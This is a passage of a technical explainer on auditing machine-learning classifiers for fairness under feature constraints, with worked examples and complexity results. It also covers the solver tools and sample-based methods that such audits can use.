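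Ignatiev and colleagues also describe a shortcut that is safe only without constraints. An auditor can test a whole classifier by comparing only inputs that differ in a single protected feature. This works because if changing several protected features alters a decision, changing them one at a time must alter it at some step. With constraints, the steps in between may be impossible. Suppose an employer pays a bonus only to men who met their goals, and the data have separate columns for "male" and "female". Changing a record from a man to a woman changes both columns, and changing just one describes someone who is both or neither. An auditor who used the shortcut over feasible inputs would find no pairs to compare and would clear an openly discriminatory rule.

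### When a pass settles the matter for a whole classifier

Cooper and Bousdira prove that if no constraint links protected to unprotected features, the constrained flip test, existential fairness and universal fairness always give the same verdict on a classifier as a whole. With or without such links, universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies passing the flip test. The proof therefore only has to show that, without them, passing the flip test implies universal fairness.

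Suppose a classifier passes, and take any PI-explanation of its decision about Ben. Let Ann be any possible person who shares the unprotected values in that explanation. A third person with all of Ann's unprotected values and all of Ben's protected values is also possible, because Ann's values satisfy every constraint on unprotected features, Ben's satisfy every constraint on protected features, and there are no other constraints.

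The third person has every value in the explanation and so gets the same decision as Ben. The third person differs from Ann only in protected features, and the classifier passes the flip test, so Ann must get that decision too. The unprotected values in the explanation therefore guarantee the decision on their own. A PI-explanation contains no unneeded values, so it cannot include a protected one.

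If a constraint links the two kinds of feature, the third person may be impossible. For example, if Ann took the three months' leave that only women can take, the third person would be a man who took that leave.

The theorem applies to the bonus formula with separate columns for "male" and "female" because its only constraint is between those two protected columns. A single solver question can therefore show that every bonus decision is universally fair. In a larger audit that protects both sex and race, if no constraint links race to anything else, the auditor can also run the test with only race protected and get a full answer about race. Sex needs a separate run, and its links to pregnancy or leave may require more work.

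For a single decision, existential and universal fairness can still give different verdicts. Ignatiev and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. When an unemployed woman complains, the bank replies that it would have refused an unemployed man too, and she replies that it refuses all women. Both explanations are correct, so the refusal is existentially but not universally fair. The classifier as a whole fails by every standard, since an employed man and an employed woman get different answers.

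### Single decisions when constraints stay within one group

Someone who appeals against a decision needs a verdict on that decision. An earlier section described one result that helps. If no constraint links protected to unprotected features, a decision with a fair explanation over all inputs also has one over the feasible inputs. Cooper and Bousdira prove two more results for cases where the constraints involve only one kind of feature:

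- If they involve only unprotected features, a decision has a fair explanation over the feasible inputs exactly when it has one over all inputs.
- If they involve only protected features, and every explanation over all inputs is fair, then every explanation over the feasible inputs is fair too.

The result about unprotected features holds because, in that case, a fair explanation exists exactly when everyone with the same unprotected values gets the same decision. Nothing restricts the protected features, so all of those people are possible, and removing impossible inputs leaves them all in the comparison.

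If the constraints concern only protected features, a decision with an unfair explanation over the feasible inputs also has one over all inputs. Adding the rest of the person's protected values to the original explanation gives a larger set. Every input that matches this set is feasible, because it has the person's own protected values, which satisfy the constraints. The larger set therefore guarantees the decision over all inputs. We can then delete values until removing any more would lose that guarantee. At least one protected value must remain. Otherwise, the remaining values, all of which were in the original explanation, would have been enough on their own, and the original explanation would have contained an unneeded protected value.

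In the earlier example of a bonus rule that mentions pregnancy, the only explanation over all inputs for the decision about a pregnant woman who met her goals is {female, met goals}. When the auditor excludes pregnant men, the explanation becomes {met goals}, so a constraint between protected features changes the verdict from unfair to fair.

Constraints between unprotected features cannot affect whether a fair explanation exists, but they can remove or add unfair explanations. In the medical-certificate example, the link between sick leave and employment removed {on sick leave, female} as an explanation. The limit of one spouse added {male} as an explanation for the married man's acceptance.

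| Verdict over all inputs | Constraints on protected features only | Constraints on unprotected features only | Constraints that link the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some explanation is fair | still true | still true | can change (adoption) |
| No explanation is fair | can change (pregnancy) | still true | can change (training course) |
| Every explanation is fair | still true | can change (spouses) | can change (adoption) |
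| Some explanation is unfair | can change (pregnancy) | can change (sick leave) | can change (training course) |

This is useful when the list of constraints may be incomplete. If all the constraints are between protected columns, as when a data set stores race in six columns, the auditor can trust decisions that look fair over all inputs and investigate only those that look unfair. If all the constraints are between unprotected features, an auditor who requires only one fair explanation can ignore them.

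### When constraints link protected and unprotected features

Even with such links, the constrained flip test can settle many decisions. Cooper and Bousdira call the constraints loose at a person unless one of the person's protected values is shared by every possible person with the same unprotected values and also by someone whose unprotected values differ. In practice, looseness nearly always means that, for each protected feature, there is a possible person with the same unprotected values but a different value of that feature. A solver can check this with one query per protected feature.

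A decision that passes the constrained flip test is existentially fair if the constraints are loose at the person it concerns. A decision that passes has a sufficient reason with no protected value. A reason with a protected value could displace that reason only if it covered everyone the first one covers and more. The protected value would then cover everyone who shares the person's unprotected values, as well as other people, and looseness rules this out.

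In the home-working example, the constraints are loose for the six kinds of employee who have a possible counterpart of the other sex. The rule passes the test, so its decisions for these six are existentially fair, and the auditor needs to look for explanations only for the other five.

When there are several protected features, the flip test can miss unfair treatment even if a person has a counterpart. Suppose the company that pays bonuses only to men also records race, another protected feature. A woman who took the three months' leave has possible counterparts of other races, but none of the other sex. The constraints are not loose at her, because everyone who took that leave is a woman, and many women did not take it. The company's refusal to pay her a bonus passes the flip test, but it is still unfair.

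Looseness depends only on the constraints, so an auditor can check it before seeing the classifier and reuse the result whenever the company retrains its model. But looseness doesn't guarantee universal fairness. For example, if a museum's data record only whether visitors are over 67 and whether they receive a pension, and the two values always match, the constraints are loose, but "over 67" is still one of the explanations for free entry.

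Looseness can also fail when a decision is fair. An unemployed applicant for the free course cannot be on maternity leave, and "not on leave" covers many employed people too, so the constraints are not loose at that applicant. But "not on leave" doesn't guarantee a free course, so it cannot replace "not employed" as the explanation.

Cooper and Bousdira therefore define a second condition that takes the classifier into account. A decision is disentangled if the person's unprotected values together guarantee it, and no sufficient set containing a protected value covers all the same people and more. The applicant's free course meets this condition, as do the other decisions under that rule. Every disentangled decision is existentially fair. A decision that passes the flip test where the constraints are loose is always disentangled, so this condition settles every case that looseness settles.

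A decision can be existentially fair without being disentangled. Under the adoption rule that requires the child to match both parents, a mixed-race couple whose child matches only the second is refused. The two unprotected values guarantee refusal, but so does being a mixed-race couple, which covers more people, so the decision is not disentangled. It is still existentially fair because "the child does not match the first parent" is also a PI-explanation, as the earlier table showed, and that explanation is fair.

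For cases like this, the auditor has to examine the explanations themselves. Cooper and Amgoud give a procedure for finding one:

1. Start with all of the person's values.
2. Look for another sufficient set of their values that covers everyone the current set covers and more. Only values shared by everyone in the current coverage need to be considered.
3. If there is one, switch to it and repeat step 2. With n features, the search takes at most n rounds.
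4. When there is no broader set, delete any values that the set does not need, keeping the coverage the same.

For the same-race couple who match the child under the original adoption rule, the procedure starts with all three values, which cover only same-race couples who match the child. It then switches to {s}, which also covers same-race couples whose child matches neither parent. No set of values that covers more couples guarantees acceptance, so the procedure stops.

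The procedure returns only one explanation. If that explanation is fair, the decision is existentially fair. If it contains a protected feature, the decision is not universally fair, but a fair explanation may also exist. For the mixed-race couple under the stricter rule, the procedure could return either "the child does not match the first parent" or "mixed-race couple", depending on which broader set it reaches first. To show that no fair explanation exists, the auditor would have to rule out every candidate.

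### How hard are the tests?

The constrained flip test checks whether a certain pair of people exists. Verifying a proposed pair is easy, but in the worst case every known method for finding one takes time exponential in the number of features. Testing for a fair PI-explanation is harder because its conditions are nested. There must be a fair reason such that, for every broader rival with a protected feature, some possible person is a counterexample to the rival.

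Computer scientists rank such problems in the polynomial hierarchy by how often the question switches between "there is" and "for every". SAT is on the first level. The table gives Cooper and Bousdira's results for classifiers that can evaluate any one input quickly.

| Test | Level | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained flip test of a classifier | first | coNP-complete |
| Looseness or disentangledness | at most second | Π₂ᵖ |
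| Existential fairness of one decision | at most third | Σ₃ᵖ |
| Universal fairness of one decision or a classifier | at most third | Π₃ᵖ |
| Existential fairness of a classifier | at most fourth | Π₄ᵖ |

"Complete" means that a problem is as hard as any in its class. For the flip test, the proof takes an arbitrary formula and builds a classifier with one extra feature, the only protected one. The classifier accepts if that feature is true and otherwise outputs the value of the formula. It passes the test exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast method for every flip test would also quickly recognise formulas that are always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

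The other rows give only upper bounds. Cooper and Bousdira leave open whether the problem of deciding if a fair (or unfair) PI-explanation exists is complete for the third level. But Cooper and Amgoud prove that one part of the work, checking whether a given sufficient reason has the widest possible coverage, is already complete for the second level.

Existential fairness has the higher bound for a whole classifier, although it is the weaker standard. Checking a whole classifier puts "for every person" in front of the condition for a single decision. This adds a switch between "for every" and "there is" for existential fairness, whose condition begins with "there is", but not for universal fairness, whose condition already begins with "for every".

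Constraints account for much of this difficulty. Ignatiev and colleagues place existential fairness of a decision without constraints in the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, and universal fairness in the second. Testing a classifier is also easier under some kinds of constraints. It is coNP-complete for universal fairness if no constraint links protected to unprotected features, and for existential fairness if the constraints are loose everywhere.

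For a small classifier, an auditor can check every set of features for every feasible input. The home-working rule has 11 feasible kinds of employee and 16 sets of features for each. With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets per person. The auditor could then use a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, which handles questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every". But Cooper and Bousdira concede that the complexity makes their definitions hard to apply in practice.

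### Faster solvers and larger models

Auditors can encode several common kinds of model as formulas for a solver. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes encodings for random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and for boosted trees. Auditors can add constraints between features to the same formula. Finding one sufficient reason then takes a number of solver checks proportional to the number of features, as in the deletion procedure used for Scott's college admission.

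Solvers are also improving quickly. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the German research group SAtRes, gives results from that year's SAT Competition. The main-track winner solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The group's own solver, running on 800 processor cores, solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds.

AI now writes some of the best solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), AI agents improved five solvers from 2024 until they beat the winners of the 2025 competition. Green and colleagues had an agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of similar problems. Each cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to produce. Including the time to check their answers, these specialized solvers were about five times as fast on average as the best of four competition-winning solvers for each family. A regulator that audits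 many similar lending models might benefit from its own specialized solver, although the benchmarks don't show how large the gain would be for fairness audits.

If the time needed doubles with each extra feature in the worst case, a solver that is five times as fast can handle only two more features in the same time. Real problems are often much easier, so the practical gain may be larger.

The difficulty of an audit also depends on the type of model. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) shows that checking whether a condition guarantees a decision is easy for a perceptron, a kind of linear classifier, but coNP-complete for neural networks with several layers. These results assume that every input is possible. With arbitrary constraints, even finding one feasible input can be as hard as SAT, so an audit can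 be hard even when the model's scoring formula is simple.

For large neural networks, exact methods are usually too slow. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a method for deep networks that earlier logic-based tools could not handle.

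*FAME* uses cautious bounds, so its explanations guarantee the decision within the range of inputs considered but may include features that aren't needed. An explanation without protected features is therefore good evidence that the decision doesn't need them, but one that includes sex could be a false alarm. The range usually contains only small changes to one input, such as noise in a photograph. Changing someone's recorded sex is not a small change, so a fairness auditor would need a range that includes every possible value of the protected features. Even then, the explanation might not have the widest coverage, so it could show that a decision passes the constrained flip test but not that it is existentially fair.

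### Classifiers that an auditor can only query

An auditor who can submit inputs and see the decisions can run the constrained flip test on one person by trying every feasible combination of protected values. With two sexes and six races, this takes at most 12 queries. The test works even when a company won't reveal its model or the model is too complicated to write as a usable formula. If the decision passes and the constraints are loose at that person, the decision is existentially fair. The auditor can establish this without seeing the model, because looseness depends only on the constraints.

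Testing a whole classifier this way gives a weaker result. One failure proves that the classifier is unfair, but if every sampled input passes, others could still fail. If 3,000 people drawn at random from the feasible inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 feasible inputs would fail.

The auditor needs explanations for people at whom the constraints are not loose, and Cooper and Amgoud propose calculating these from a sample. The auditor collects feasible inputs and the classifier's decisions on them, then looks for feature values that guarantee a decision within the sample. Coverage also counts only inputs in the sample. With m inputs and n features, the number of steps needed to find a PI-explanation grows no faster than m²n². For 1,000 inputs and 50 features, that is about 2.5 billion simple steps, which a computer can manage. By comparison, 50 yes/no features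 have more than a thousand trillion possible inputs.

However, explanations from a sample can contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of classifying animals as mammals or non-mammals. One explanation is that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and another is that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both hold in a sample without a platypus, but they conflict for a platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young milk. Explanations that hold over all feasible inputs never conflict in this way, a property that Cooper and Amgoud call coherence.

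An incoherent explanation can lead an auditor to clear an unfair decision. Suppose a company pays a bonus to every man and no woman, and in the auditor's sample all the men work full-time and all the women part-time. "Part-time" then explains every refusal and has the same coverage as "female", so each refusal looks existentially fair. But "male" explains every bonus, and a part-time man would fit both explanations. If the auditor runs the classifier on such a man, it gives him the bonus, so "part-time" no longer explains the refusals.

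An auditor can look for these conflicts systematically. Whenever explanations for opposite decisions both fit some feasible input, the auditor can run the classifier on that input and add it to the sample, which will refute at least one of the explanations. This could take many rounds, and the sample may still be misleading after no visible conflicts remain.

In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove that no sample-based method can always provide an explanation, leave out every value that the sample shows to be unnecessary, and keep all its explanations coherent, meaning free of such conflicts. One of their methods preserves coherence by using only explanations that no other explanation from the sample contradicts. In a data set of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, "gives milk" is enough to classify an antelope as a mammal, but the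 coherent explanation they found with this method needed 14 features. In a fairness audit, an explanation that long would probably include a protected feature whether or not it affected the decision.

Their other approach is to build a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every input in the sample, and explain the tree instead. The explanations are then coherent, but the tree and the classifier may classify people outside the sample differently. An auditor could clear a company based on a rule that its classifier does not follow. If the tree treats two possible people who differ only in sex differently, the auditor can check the finding by submitting both to the real classifier. An explanation from the tree that indicates fairness is harder to confirm, because it has to hold for everyone it covers.
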